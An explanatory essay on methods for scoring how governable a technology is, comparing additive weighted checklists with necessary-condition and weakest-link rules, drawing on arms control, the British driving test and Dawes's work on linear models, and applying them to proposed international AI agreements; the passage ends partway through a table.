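# Additive and necessary-condition scoring of whether a technology can be governed

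## What a governability score is made of

A technology's governability is the likelihood that states or firms would agree on a given kind of regime for it and that the regime would hold. A regime is the set of agreed rules, bodies and practices by which states or firms restrain a technology, such as a missile treaty and the inspectors who count the missiles. One common way to judge the governability of a dangerous new technology is to list what successful past regimes had in common, such as cheating being easy to spot or only two governments having to agree, and check the technology against that list.

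Two analysts can score the governability of the same technology, agree on every fact, and still reach opposite verdicts. Suppose both believe that only three countries can build a new weapon, that all three fear it, and that none of them could tell whether the others were building it in secret. The first analyst counts two strengths and one weakness and thinks a treaty has fair prospects. The second thinks no treaty can survive undetectable cheating, and so rules one out without weighing the strengths. More research on the weapon will not resolve their disagreement, which is about how to combine the facts.

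A verdict on whether a technology can be governed has six parts, though an analyst may leave some unstated. The first two are a particular regime and a definition of success for it. The third is a list of conditions, which are features of the technology or its politics that analysts expect to help a regime succeed. The fourth is the reading the assessor gives the technology on each condition, as a yes or no or as a number from 0 to 1. The fifth is a scoring rule, which combines the readings into one result, and the sixth is a pass mark, which sets how good that result has to be.

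### The driving test

The British car driving test has the same parts. It determines whether a person may drive a car unsupervised, and the government's guide *Understanding your driving test result* treats lorries, buses and coaches separately. The examiner watches things such as observation at junctions, use of mirrors and control of the steering, and records three kinds of fault. The current rules, in *Driving test faults and your result*, define a dangerous fault as one that involves actual danger to people or property, a serious fault as one that is potentially dangerous, and a driving fault, or "minor", as one that is not potentially dangerous. A candidate passes with no more than 15 minors and no serious or dangerous faults.

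Driving examiners combine two methods. They add up minor faults and compare the total with a limit, which is an additive rule. Adding allows compensation, meaning that a strong reading in one place makes up for a weak one in another, so a candidate who starts clumsily can still pass by driving cleanly for the rest of the test. But a single serious fault fails the candidate, however well they drive otherwise. The test is therefore a mixed rule that permits compensation only within limits. Those limits can also shift during the drive, since an examiner may treat a minor fault as serious if the candidate keeps repeating it.

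Suppose a second examiner watches the same drive from the back seat, gives five points for a serious fault and one for a minor fault, and passes anyone with 15 points or fewer. A candidate whose only mistake is one serious fault fails with the official examiner but passes easily with the second.

### Necessary and sufficient

If a necessary condition for a result is not met, the result does not happen. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003), the front door is locked and nobody wants to break it down, so using the key is necessary for opening it. A sufficient condition guarantees the result. If a family has decided to celebrate if John wins his race, his winning is sufficient for a celebration, though they might also celebrate for another reason.

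A condition can be necessary without being sufficient. A learner who avoids every serious fault in a driving test can still fail by making 16 minor ones. But if a condition is necessary for success, its absence is sufficient for failure. An analyst who calls easy detection of cheating a necessary condition is therefore predicting that every regime without it will fail, however good everything else looks.

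Policy writers use "necessary" more loosely than this. In the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) describes the tools for governing non-physical assets, such as secret information, as "often necessary but not sufficient". Strictly, a condition that is only often necessary is not necessary, so the reader has to decide whether such a phrase means a firm requirement or a strong recommendation.

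The encyclopedia also separates a reason why something happened from a reason for thinking that it happened. If seminars are always good when a certain Lambert attends, he may make them good, or he may be skilled at picking the good ones. Conditions drawn from history are ambiguous in the same way. If successful treaties tended to have thorough inspections, the inspections may have kept the parties honest, or the parties may have admitted inspectors because they already wanted restraint. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, insists that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none. Either kind of condition can help an analyst predict whether a regime will succeed, but a government has grounds for thinking that supplying a missing condition will improve the regime's chances only if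 that condition is a reason why regimes succeed.

### Conditions and readings

Three conditions come up often in work on AI and on weapons. One is verifiability, or how well one party can find out whether another is keeping the rules. It matters because, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), countries will be more willing to act cautiously if they are confident that rivals are not exploiting their caution by cutting corners. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that verification was a dominant theme in their proposals for institutions and agreements.

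Actor number is how many parties must take part for the regime to work. Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that fewer is better, because a widely spread weapon involves more countries in the negotiations, whereas in the Cold War two superpowers could often settle a matter between them. Actor number may differ from the number of signatories, since a treaty with a hundred members may depend on three of them, and a treaty between two states may fail because a third never joined.

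Consensus means that the parties that matter agree that the danger is real and want restraint. Vermeer gives it great weight because American controls on encryption products worked while the government and other interested parties agreed on what the rules should be, and failed once they no longer did. Parties can agree about the danger without agreeing about restraint. In Vermeer's account, genetic engineers broadly agreed that their field carried real risks even when they disagreed about what to do.

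In addition to these three conditions, Lamberth and Scharre include how clear a rule is, whether states have enough control over their own forces to obey it, how horrible a weapon seems and how much military value it has. They use military value to explain why most of the world has renounced chemical weapons while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach, although nuclear weapons are far more horrible. An assessor who scored both weapons only on verifiability, number of actors and consensus would have no direct way to register that difference in value. It is easy to leave a condition off the list without noticing that doing so assumes it has no effect.

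The readings also involve choices. Vermeer's table compares four technologies on four characteristics, mostly with a yes or no. Nuclear technology and encryption products both get a yes for security risks and for dual use, meaning that they have civilian as well as military applications. They differ on the other two characteristics: nuclear technology has high barriers to entry and physical assets that governments can control, and encryption has neither. The Internet's barriers to entry are listed as "decreasing over time", and the answers for genetic engineering are marked as describing policies at the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for their own experiments. Every reading applies to a particular time. Vermeer, who is looking for the past model that best fits each possible future of AI, does not total the answers. Anyone who wanted to would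 first have to decide which answers count in favour of a governance regime, since a yes for controllable assets plainly does and a yes for dual use does not.

### Naming the regime

These readings mean little until the assessor specifies which regime they are for. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban called for on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three a year, and the United States was asking for seven. They did not agree on a complete ban, but later that year they signed a treaty that left out underground tests. Whether nuclear testing was governable in 1963 therefore depends on which of the two bans is being assessed.

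Proposals for AI differ at least as much. A ban on large training runs, the long computations on thousands of specialised chips that produce AI models, works only if everyone capable of such a run refrains. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt of this general kind, to stop developers before they build AI far more capable than any human, and argues that if only the cautious stop, others will carry on. Each party would want assurance that no other had a secret project, and would have to fear the technology enough to give up the gains it expected.

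Daley calls a duty to report a weaker bargain than a cap on what AI systems can do, because development would continue and governments would only have to agree that they would rather avoid being surprised, not that advanced AI is too dangerous to build. In the case Daley works through, the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and a joint body would compare information from laboratories and data centres with inventories of chips. The need for verification hardly falls, though, because monitors must still be able to find a large run that nobody declared. The number of actors is also more than two, because other states host chips and cloud services and a working regime would depend on their help.

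In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A norm like this restricts how armed forces use AI and leaves laboratories' training runs alone. Much of what it covers happens inside command systems that outsiders cannot see. Lamberth and Scharre think an adversary probably could not observe whether a state was respecting limits on AI in the command of its nuclear weapons. The norm would require its parties to give up less than a ban on training runs would, but it may be harder to check.

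Some arrangements need almost no checking. China and the US agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026), and each side will learn soon enough whether the other answers. AI therefore has no single level of verifiability, because verifiability depends on the wording of the rule as well as on the machines. For this reason, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) considers how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check.

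### Defining success

Even when the regime is specified, the same record can count as a success or a failure, depending on the measure. Vermeer lists among the clear successes of nuclear governance that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and that only ten states have acquired one, though President Kennedy had feared there would be 15, 20 or 25 by the 1970s. The record on reducing arsenals is much poorer, and the established nuclear powers are still modernising theirs.

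Vermeer defines governance failure as an outcome that most people consider adverse and that results from a breach of existing controls. This covers the Chinese scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 in violation of his country's regulations, but not failed attempts to establish controls, which leave nothing to breach. Since governability includes the chance that the parties would agree to controls, an assessor needs a definition that also counts failed negotiations.

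Lamberth and Scharre treat success as a spectrum. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention, which they rank among the most effective agreements, has had violators, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty restrained the superpowers for a period and then collapsed. A yes-or-no score therefore needs a cutoff for how many years of restraint count as success. For Daley's reporting duty, the measure would be how quickly monitors detect an undeclared training run, because finding it after the developers have trained and copied the model is too late for a warning.

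### The rule and the pass mark

Published assessments do not always state their scoring rule, and sometimes readers can only infer it from the wording. Lamberth and Scharre write that arms control is more likely to succeed as it becomes more desirable and more feasible, which sounds like additive scoring, where a little more of any condition slightly improves the odds. Later in the same article, they call the ability to verify compliance essential to an agreement's long-term success, and add that an agreement with clear language and all the necessary states on board could falter without it. That sounds like a necessary condition, although "could falter" is much weaker than "will fail". The article is compatible with either rule, so an analyst who used its list of conditions and agreed with its assessment of each would still have to choose a scoring rule.

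The pass mark is also a choice. For a single necessary condition, it is a floor, the lowest reading at which the condition counts as met. The three and the seven inspections of 1963 were rival floors for verifiability. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert, and each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept. The officials who run the driving test can at least see the effects of their limits. Candidates in Great Britain failed 48 of every 100 tests in June 2026, according to *Driving test marking, faults and results*. Assessors of governability have only a few past regimes to learn from and no official figure for how many faults a regime can survive.

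## How additive checklists turn conditions into points

An additive rule gives every condition a share of the final score. The assessor multiplies each reading by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with the pass mark:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An additive checklist gives a technology the score S = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and passes it if S is at least the pass mark T. Here n is the number of conditions, x₁ is the reading on the first condition and w₁ is that condition's weight. The readings run from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1, so S lies between 0 and 1. *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005), a paper for the European Commission's research centre, describes this formula as the standard way to build the indexes that international organisations use to rank countries.

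An assessor might give the earlier example, a weapon that three countries fear and can build in secret, 0.9 for actor number, 0.9 for consensus and 0 for verifiability. If each condition has a weight of one third, the total is 0.6, so the weapon counts as governable with a pass mark of 0.5.

### Choices behind the total

The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* guides civil servants who score policy options this way. They begin by choosing criteria, which correspond to conditions here. The criteria should cover every difference between the options that matters to the people deciding, and none should cause another. If an expert cannot score an option on one criterion without knowing its score on another, the two may be causally linked. Two correlated criteria can both stay on the list unless there is a clear causal link between them.

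Each condition then needs a direction. More actors make agreement harder, so a technology must get fewer points as the number of actors rises. Some features have no clear direction. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a think-tank study of past attempts to restrain weapons, summarizes six criteria that Sean Watts proposed for predicting whether a weapon will resist regulation. One is novelty, which has a mixed record. States tried to regulate aerial bombardment when it was new but resisted regulation of submarines, so an assessor who added or subtracted points for novelty would be guessing.

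The assessor also has to decide which facts count as 0 and which as 1. The UK government gives the best option on each criterion 100 points and the worst 0, and places the others in between. An assessor judging a single technology has no other options to compare it with, so they have to choose the ends of the scale themselves. Suppose a regime that needs only two states gets a 1 for actor number. If a regime that needs ten states gets a 0, one that needs six has a reading of 0.5. If the 0 is set at 190 states instead, the six-state regime has a reading of 0.98.

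Weights depend on the scale too. The British guidance warns against setting them by importance alone. A family buying a car may care most about safety, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, safety should have a low weight because it barely distinguishes them. Analysts therefore ask how large the gap is between the best and worst options on a criterion, and how much that gap matters. For governability, they would ask how much a regime's prospects would improve if one condition went from the bottom of its scale to the top.

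Officials can choose the best of several options by picking the one with the highest total, but they need a pass mark to judge whether a single technology is governable. To base that mark on evidence, an assessor would have to score many past regimes with the same conditions and weights, then find the total that best separates those that held from those that failed.

### Weights as exchange rates

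Because the total is a weighted sum, a higher reading on one condition can make up for a lower reading on another. If the reading on condition j falls by d, the total falls by wⱼ × d, and the reading on another condition, r, has to rise by (wⱼ ÷ wᵣ) × d to restore it. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in consensus makes up for a loss of 0.1 in verifiability. If verifiability has a weight of 0.5 and consensus 0.25, consensus has to rise by 0.2 to make up for the same loss.

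Munda and Nardo point out that this exchange rate is the same everywhere on the scale. A fall in verifiability from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the total score by as much as a fall from 0.1 to 0. That is a strong assumption for arms control, where losing one of several ways to detect cheating may matter much less than losing the last one.

People who build indexes usually choose weights to show how important each item is. Munda and Nardo argue that this is a mistake whenever the index is a sum, because the weights in a sum depend on the units of measurement and importance does not. In their example, an analyst building a sustainability index decides that losing one percentage point of protected species is worth €100 million of national income. In a country of a million people, that is €100 per person. If the analyst switches from total income to income per person, the ratio between the two weights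 has to change from 100 million to 100, even though nobody has changed their mind about how much species matter.

An assessor can set the weights consistently by finding pairs of cases that seem equally good. For example, they might judge that a regime with 0.6 for verifiability and 0.5 for consensus has the same prospects as one with 0.5 for verifiability and 0.7 for consensus. Then 0.1 of verifiability is worth 0.2 of consensus, so verifiability should have twice the weight. With n conditions, n − 1 such comparisons are enough to fix all the weights. Munda and Nardo consider this the only sound method for a sum, but it requires exact readings, and few people could say with confidence whether a regime's verifiability is 0.5 or 0.6.

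### The case for equal weights

Good weights are hard to find, but the psychologist Robyn Dawes found that in many settings the weights hardly matter. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) distinguishes two kinds of additive formula. A "proper" formula uses the weights that best fit the outcomes in past data. An "improper" one uses weights chosen some other way, such as by intuition or by making them all equal.

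One of the studies covered psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. Faculty members rated 111 students a few years after admission, and Dawes compared how well different methods predicted those ratings, using correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's ratings correlated only .19 with the later ones, though this figure is based on just 23 students. A proper formula that combined a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached .38 on students whose data had not been used to set the weights. Weighting the three items equally gave .48.

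Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan had compared several methods in five studies, including this one. They also tried 10,000 sets of random weights in each study, fixing only the sign of each weight.

| What the study predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in patients | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
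| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every study, and even random weights did at least as well as the judges. In the first study, only five of the 29 clinical psychologists outperformed equal weights.

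Dawes explains these results by arguing that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

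The exact weights matter little because different weightings tend to put cases in a similar order. If two items, X and Y, are unrelated, and one assessor gives Y twice the weight of X while another does the reverse, their totals still have a correlation of .80. Fitted weights also contain errors when data are scarce. According to *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026), equal weights can predict better when those errors are larger than the real differences in importance between the items. Dawes puts the threshold at 15 or 20 cases per item. The table fits this, since fitted weights predicted better in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores, while equal weights predicted better on new cases in the studies of student grades, which had 90 students and ten items.

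Equal weights can also help when people disagree about values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet that was better at stopping an attacker from shooting back, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers asked the policymakers what they cared about and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three ratings equally. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them seriously, and the city council accepted it. Dawes adds in a footnote that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any set of weights would have picked one of those eight.

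### When the result does not carry over

Dawes attaches several conditions to the result. The assessor must put the items on a common scale and know whether a higher reading on each one improves or worsens the outcome. The direction of that effect must stay the same whatever the other readings are. The items should also not be negatively correlated, which would mean that cases strong on one tend to be weak on another. In the extreme case, where Y is always the exact opposite of X, the two assessors with reversed weights would rank the cases in opposite orders.

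Negative correlations between conditions may be common among past treaties. Dawes notes that grades and test scores are negatively correlated among admitted students, because someone with poor grades usually needed a high test score to get in. Governments may select treaties in a similar way. If they negotiate over hard-to-monitor weapons only when they badly want restraint, past treaties with weaker verifiability will tend to have stronger consensus, even if the two conditions are unrelated among weapons in general.

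The evidence also mostly compares formulas with human intuition, so it gives little reason to prefer addition over other fixed procedures. As *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* points out, people can apply a rule consistently even if it isn't additive. An assessor who fails every technology that lacks verifiability is also following a fixed procedure. Dawes's studies do count against relying on an expert's overall impression of a proposed AI treaty's chances after reading about it.

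Remus and Jenicke objected that a correlation ignores the consequences of rejecting a good applicant or accepting a bad one. Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative, as when a university wants the best applicants for its places or a police force wants the best bullet. But whether a technology is governable does not depend on how it compares with others. If an assessor added 0.2 to every technology's total and kept the same cut-off, the ranking and all the correlations would stay the same, but many more technologies would pass.

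The most serious problem arises when one factor can block the outcome. Suppose a regime holds only if its members can detect cheating and at least one of two other conditions is also met. An additive rule that requires any two of the three conditions is right for seven of the eight possible combinations. It fails only when both of the other conditions are met but nobody can detect cheating, as with the weapon that three countries can build in secret. If few past cases had that combination, the rule would have an excellent record but still be wrong about this weapon.

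The ellipse study in the table shows that additive rules can approximate some interactions. The experimenters multiplied the values for size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and added the three products, so the effect of each feature depended on the other two. An equally weighted sum of the features still correlated .97 with the true values. But no single feature could reduce the true value to zero, because an ellipse with a zero for greyness still had the product of its size and eccentricity.

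### Eight traits of a successful ban

Rebecca Crootof's checklist for weapon bans resembles an additive rule, but it doesn't add up a score. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015) reviews past attempts to ban weapons, from crossbows to blinding lasers, and identifies eight traits that seem to make a ban more likely to succeed. Crootof counts a ban as successful if states enact it and it limits use of the weapon. She then applies the traits to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision about each one.

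| Trait that favours a ban | Reading for autonomous weapons in 2015 |
|---|---|
| The weapon causes needless injury or suffering | Little weight either way |
| The weapon is inherently indiscriminate | Little weight either way |
| The weapon is ineffective | Against: it can react faster than a human |
| Other means can achieve the same objective | Against: many of its tasks have no substitute |
| The ban is clear and narrow | Against: future uses are unclear and breaches are hard to see |
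| Earlier rules cover the weapon or a similar one | Little weight either way: no directly relevant rules |
| The public is concerned and civil society is active | In favour: a strong campaign |
| Enough states are committed | Against: only a few called for a ban |

Crootof concludes that a successful ban is unlikely, but she does not add up the traits or settle their relative weight. An additive rule gives the same answer. If a trait in favour counts as one point, an unclear trait as half a point and a trait against as zero, autonomous weapons score 2.5 out of 8, or 0.31. If unclear traits also count as zero, the score is 0.13.

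Equal weights are hard to avoid because, by Dawes's rule of thumb, fitting weights to eight traits would require 120 to 160 past cases, and Crootof's appendix covers only nine kinds of weapon or warfare. But the traits may not matter equally. According to CNAS, Watts and Crootof agree that a weapon's effectiveness is arguably the most important factor.

Crootof writes that without the last trait, state commitment, "no ban can be concluded", so it is a necessary condition and does not belong in a sum. A weapon with the other seven traits but no state commitment would still score 7 out of 8, or 0.88.

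State commitment also causes double counting, because the other seven traits help to produce it. A highly effective weapon loses a point for being effective. It probably loses a second for having no substitute and a third because states that value it will not commit to a ban, so military value can influence three of the eight points. That share is an accident of how the list divides up the subject, though it may be about right given how much military value seems to matter. Needless injury also overlaps with public concern, which has its own point. In Crootof's account, needless injury helps a ban's chances mainly by arousing that concern and adds little directly.

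Dawes's algebra shows how much predictive power a checklist can lose when its items overlap. If three items each have a correlation of .30 with success and none with one another, their equally weighted total has a correlation of .52 with success. If all three are the same item under different names, the correlation stays at .30 because the two duplicates add no information.

CNAS avoids part of this problem by grouping the factors under desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value relative to how horrible it seems, and feasibility includes clarity, verification and the number of states needed. State commitment is no longer a separate item, because a state's desire for restraint results from the desirability factors.

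### A score for verification

A team at a two-day online event run by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre built an additive score with explicit numbers. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, describe the result, a Composite Verification Intensity Score for 31 arms control agreements. It rates each agreement from 0 to 100 using six variables:

- the number of verification mechanisms
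- how much access inspectors have
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections happen automatically
- provisions for states to use their own means of monitoring, such as satellites
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2.0, and automatic inspections and coverage of phases each have a weight of 1.5. The other two variables have lower weights because the team regards them as institutional arrangements that do not directly verify anything. With these weights, a gain of 1.33 points on automatic inspections offsets a one-point loss on depth of access, provided both use the same scale.

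| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START I, on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START, its later successor | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty, on intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA) | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty, on observation flights | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

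These numbers measure how much checking an agreement provides for, not whether it succeeded. The INF Treaty has one of the highest scores but later collapsed. The United States withdrew from the Iran deal, which also scores highly, and New START ended without a renewal. The score also differs from verifiability, since negotiators can leave an easy check out of a treaty or include an inspection that finds very little.

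Wan and colleagues found that more dangerous weapons get stricter verification, by 13.97 points on average, but with large exceptions that they attribute to politics. The treaties between Washington and Moscow scored well because both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand thorough checks. Agreements among many states had weaker verification even when the weapons were equally dangerous.

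This finding creates another risk of double counting. Suppose an assessor gives a technology points for having few actors, for consensus, and for strong inspections in its draft treaty. If the inspections are strong because a few like-minded states wrote the treaty, the third set of points partly repeats the first two.

### Verdicts that depend on the weights

The Uppsala team also built an interactive version of the score. Users can change the weights and watch the treaties move up and down the ranking, according to the web page for *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026). This lets readers see which parts of the ranking depend on the team's choice of weights.

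Small changes in the weights can change which option ranks first. In a worked example from the UK government, analysts score four options on four criteria. With weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent, Option A leads Option C by 85 points to 78.5. With weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent, Option C leads by 83 to 82.5. Options B and D are far behind in both cases, so the analysts can drop them with some confidence, but there is no clear winner between A and C.

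When a checklist has a pass mark, changing the weights can reverse the verdict on a single technology. The three-country weapon passed with a total of 0.6 under equal weights. If verifiability is weighted 0.5 and the other two conditions 0.25 each, the total drops to 0.45 and the weapon fails. An assessor can get the same result while keeping the weights equal, by listing verifiability twice, once as "outsiders can detect production" and once as "inspectors can confirm compliance". The four readings are then 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.9, and the total is again 0.45.

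### Totals that hide a zero

A total also hides how a technology scored on each condition. The three-country weapon has a glaring defect, a zero for verifiability, but its total is 0.6, the same as that of a weapon that scores 0.6 on all three conditions. Munda and Nardo give an environmental example in which an additive index lets clean air make up for a loss of drinking water, even though clean air doesn't help people who have nothing to drink.

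Raising the weight of a condition can prevent this, but only if the weight is very large. A technology with a zero on one condition and perfect readings on all the others scores 1 minus that condition's weight. The zero guarantees failure only if this score is below the pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.5, the condition would need more than half of the total weight.

Raising the pass mark high enough to rule out any technology with a zero can also rule out technologies that score well on every condition. With eight equally weighted conditions, a zero on one guarantees failure only if the pass mark is above 0.875, and a technology that scores 0.85 on every condition would then fail too. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* gives British civil servants a simpler option, which is to set a minimum for each criterion and eliminate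 the options that miss it before adding up the scores.

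## How necessary-condition rules let one gap decide

Civil servants treat a minimum as a necessary condition when they drop every option that misses it. An assessor who accepts that a condition is necessary and finds that a technology lacks it has no reason to look at the other readings.

In *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, the management researcher Jan Dul (2015) explains this using admission to American graduate schools, the setting of one of the studies Dawes used to defend adding. If a school requires a minimum score on the GRE, a standard entrance test, an applicant who scores below it faces "guaranteed failure", and a better language test or motivation letter will not help. Dawes and Dul can both be right about the same school, because the cut-off determines who can get in, while an additive formula may still best predict how well admitted students will do.

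The two rules also lead to different advice. Under an additive rule, a government can improve a regime's prospects by raising whichever reading is easiest to raise. Under a necessary-condition rule, until someone removes the bottleneck, work on anything else achieves nothing, as Dul points out for companies. Ten more years of consensus-building conferences would not help a treaty that fails because nobody can detect cheating.

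### Three ways to write the rule

The simplest version uses yes-or-no readings. A regime can succeed only if A, B and C all hold. If yes is 1 and no is 0, the assessor can multiply the readings, and a single zero makes the product zero.

The weakest-link rule works with readings between 0 and 1 and gives the whole the value of the lowest:

W = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The weapon that three countries can build in secret, which averaged 0.6, has a weakest-link score of 0.

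The last version gives each condition its own floor, f, and rules out a technology if any reading is below its floor. Success requires x₁ ≥ f₁, x₂ ≥ f₂, and so on. A weakest-link rule with a pass mark of 0.5 is the special case in which every floor is 0.5. Separate floors let an assessor require, for example, near-complete consensus but only a modest ability to detect cheating. The table compares the three-country weapon with a similar one whose production outsiders can partly observe.

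| Scoring rule | Readings 0.9, 0.9 and 0 for verifiability | Readings 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 for verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average, pass mark 0.5 | 0.6, passes | 0.73, passes |
| Weakest link, pass mark 0.5 | 0, fails | 0.4, fails |
| Floors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 for verifiability | Fails | Not ruled out |

The weakest-link rule requires comparable readings across conditions, since the assessor has to know whether 0.4 for verifiability is worse than 0.5 for actor number. The regime that needs six states scored 0.5 on one scale and 0.98 on another, so the choice of scale could decide whether actor number is the weakest link. Separate floors avoid this problem because the assessor compares each reading only with the floor for that condition.

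An average can never be lower than the smallest number in it. The political scientist Gary Goertz (2022) uses this inequality in *Exercises for Large-N Qualitative Analysis* to compare ways of combining scores. With the same scores and pass mark, any technology that passes the weakest-link rule therefore also passes an additive rule, whatever the weights. The two rules disagree only when a technology passes the additive rule but fails the weakest-link rule. Adding a condition to the list can raise or lower an average, but it can never raise the minimum.

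Goertz discusses a measure of human security by King and Murray that sets floors in this way. They class a person as in "generalized poverty" if the person falls below a threshold in any area of well-being, because nobody would call someone who faces torture secure on account of a high income. King and Murray see an advantage in not needing weights, but Goertz replies that they are weighting each area. Their method also puts a person who is tortured in the same class as a person who is both tortured and starved. An assessor who uses floors to judge governability likewise gives the same "no" to a technology with one gap and a technology with three, although the first may be much closer to a workable regime.

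### What a fail and a pass mean

If success requires A, B and C together, it requires each one. Analysts sometimes call such conditions "jointly necessary", which can wrongly suggest that success is possible without one of them. Vis and Dul (2016), in *Analyzing Relationships of Necessity Not Just in Kind But Also in Degree*, give the example of an apple pie, which needs apples and flour and therefore needs apples.

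When items are joined with "or", no single item is necessary. A pie that needs green or red apples can do without either colour, though it still needs apples. Political scientists call such items substitutable, and Goertz and William Dixon discuss substitutability alongside weakest-link measures in a chapter of Goertz's *Social science concepts* (2006). *Two-Level Theories and Fuzzy Sets* (Goertz and Mahoney, 2004) illustrates the idea with American nuclear forces, divided among aircraft, land-based missiles and submarines. An enemy could destroy any one or two of these and the United States could still strike back.

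Ways of monitoring a treaty may substitute for each other too. If either satellites or inspectors can count missiles, neither is necessary, but being able to count the missiles may be. An assessor can take the highest reading within each group of substitutes, then use the lowest reading across all the conditions. If satellites get 0.2 and inspectors 0.8, verifiability is 0.8. Listing the two as separate necessary conditions would cap the regime's score at 0.2.

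A condition can also be necessary on one route to success and irrelevant on another. Dul and colleagues, replying to a critic, point out that a condition is necessary overall only if every route requires it. Suppose some regimes hold because inspectors would catch cheating, and others hold because no member wants the weapon. Inspectors are then necessary for the first kind but not for regimes in general.

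Passing is much less informative than failing. Failing one correctly identified necessary condition is enough to justify a "no", whereas meeting every condition shows only that nothing on the list rules out success. For a favourable verdict, the assessor must also claim that the list is complete, so that the conditions are, in Goertz and Mahoney's phrase, "individually necessary and jointly sufficient". In the driving test this is true by definition, because the government decides what is enough to pass, but nobody can decree what is enough for a treaty to hold.

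### Finding necessary conditions in data

In 2000 the political scientists Bear Braumoeller and Gary Goertz published work on yes-or-no necessary conditions, which researchers commonly present in a two-by-two table. For governance regimes, the table would sort regimes by whether they met the condition and whether they succeeded. If the condition is necessary, the cell for successes without it is empty. A regime that met the condition but failed is no evidence that the condition is unnecessary, because something else may have gone wrong. The direct test is to look for a past regime that succeeded without the condition.

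Correlation, the measure behind Dawes's results, can miss a necessary condition completely. If 20 weapons treaties held and 20 collapsed, and all 40 had committed states behind them, state commitment would explain none of the difference between the two groups, even though, as Crootof observed, states cannot conclude a ban without it. Dul (2026), in the book *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, warns researchers about such trivial conditions, which are necessary but useless for telling cases apart.

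Researchers use Dul's method, Necessary Condition Analysis, to estimate whether a condition is needed and what level of it is needed for a given level of the outcome. The researcher plots every case, with the condition on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. If a high outcome requires a high level of the condition, the upper left corner of the plot is empty. The researcher draws a "ceiling line" along the edge of this empty area. The line's height at any point is the highest outcome that seems possible with that level of the condition.

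Vis and Dul applied this to 76 cases from a study of what countries need for strong high-tech exports. Exports and six possible conditions all have scores from 0 to 1. For two of the conditions, the size of the stock market and the share of university graduates, the ceilings are:

highest possible export score = 0.689 × stock market score + 0.453

highest possible export score = 0.457 × graduate score + 0.654

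A country with a stock market score of 0.65 and a graduate score of 0.75 can reach an export score of at most 0.90. Its graduate score would allow 1.00, but its stock market score limits it to 0.90, and the lower limit applies. Educating more graduates will not change that. If its stock market score rises to 0.79, both limits are about 1.00. The country may still score lower, since the limits show only what is possible.

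Reading the lines in the other direction gives the floor for each condition at any chosen target. Vis and Dul list these floors for all six conditions. The table shows the floors for the two conditions in the example and the number of conditions that are necessary at each target level.

| Target export score | Lowest stock market score | Lowest graduate score | Necessary conditions, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
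| 0.4 | No floor | No floor | 0 |
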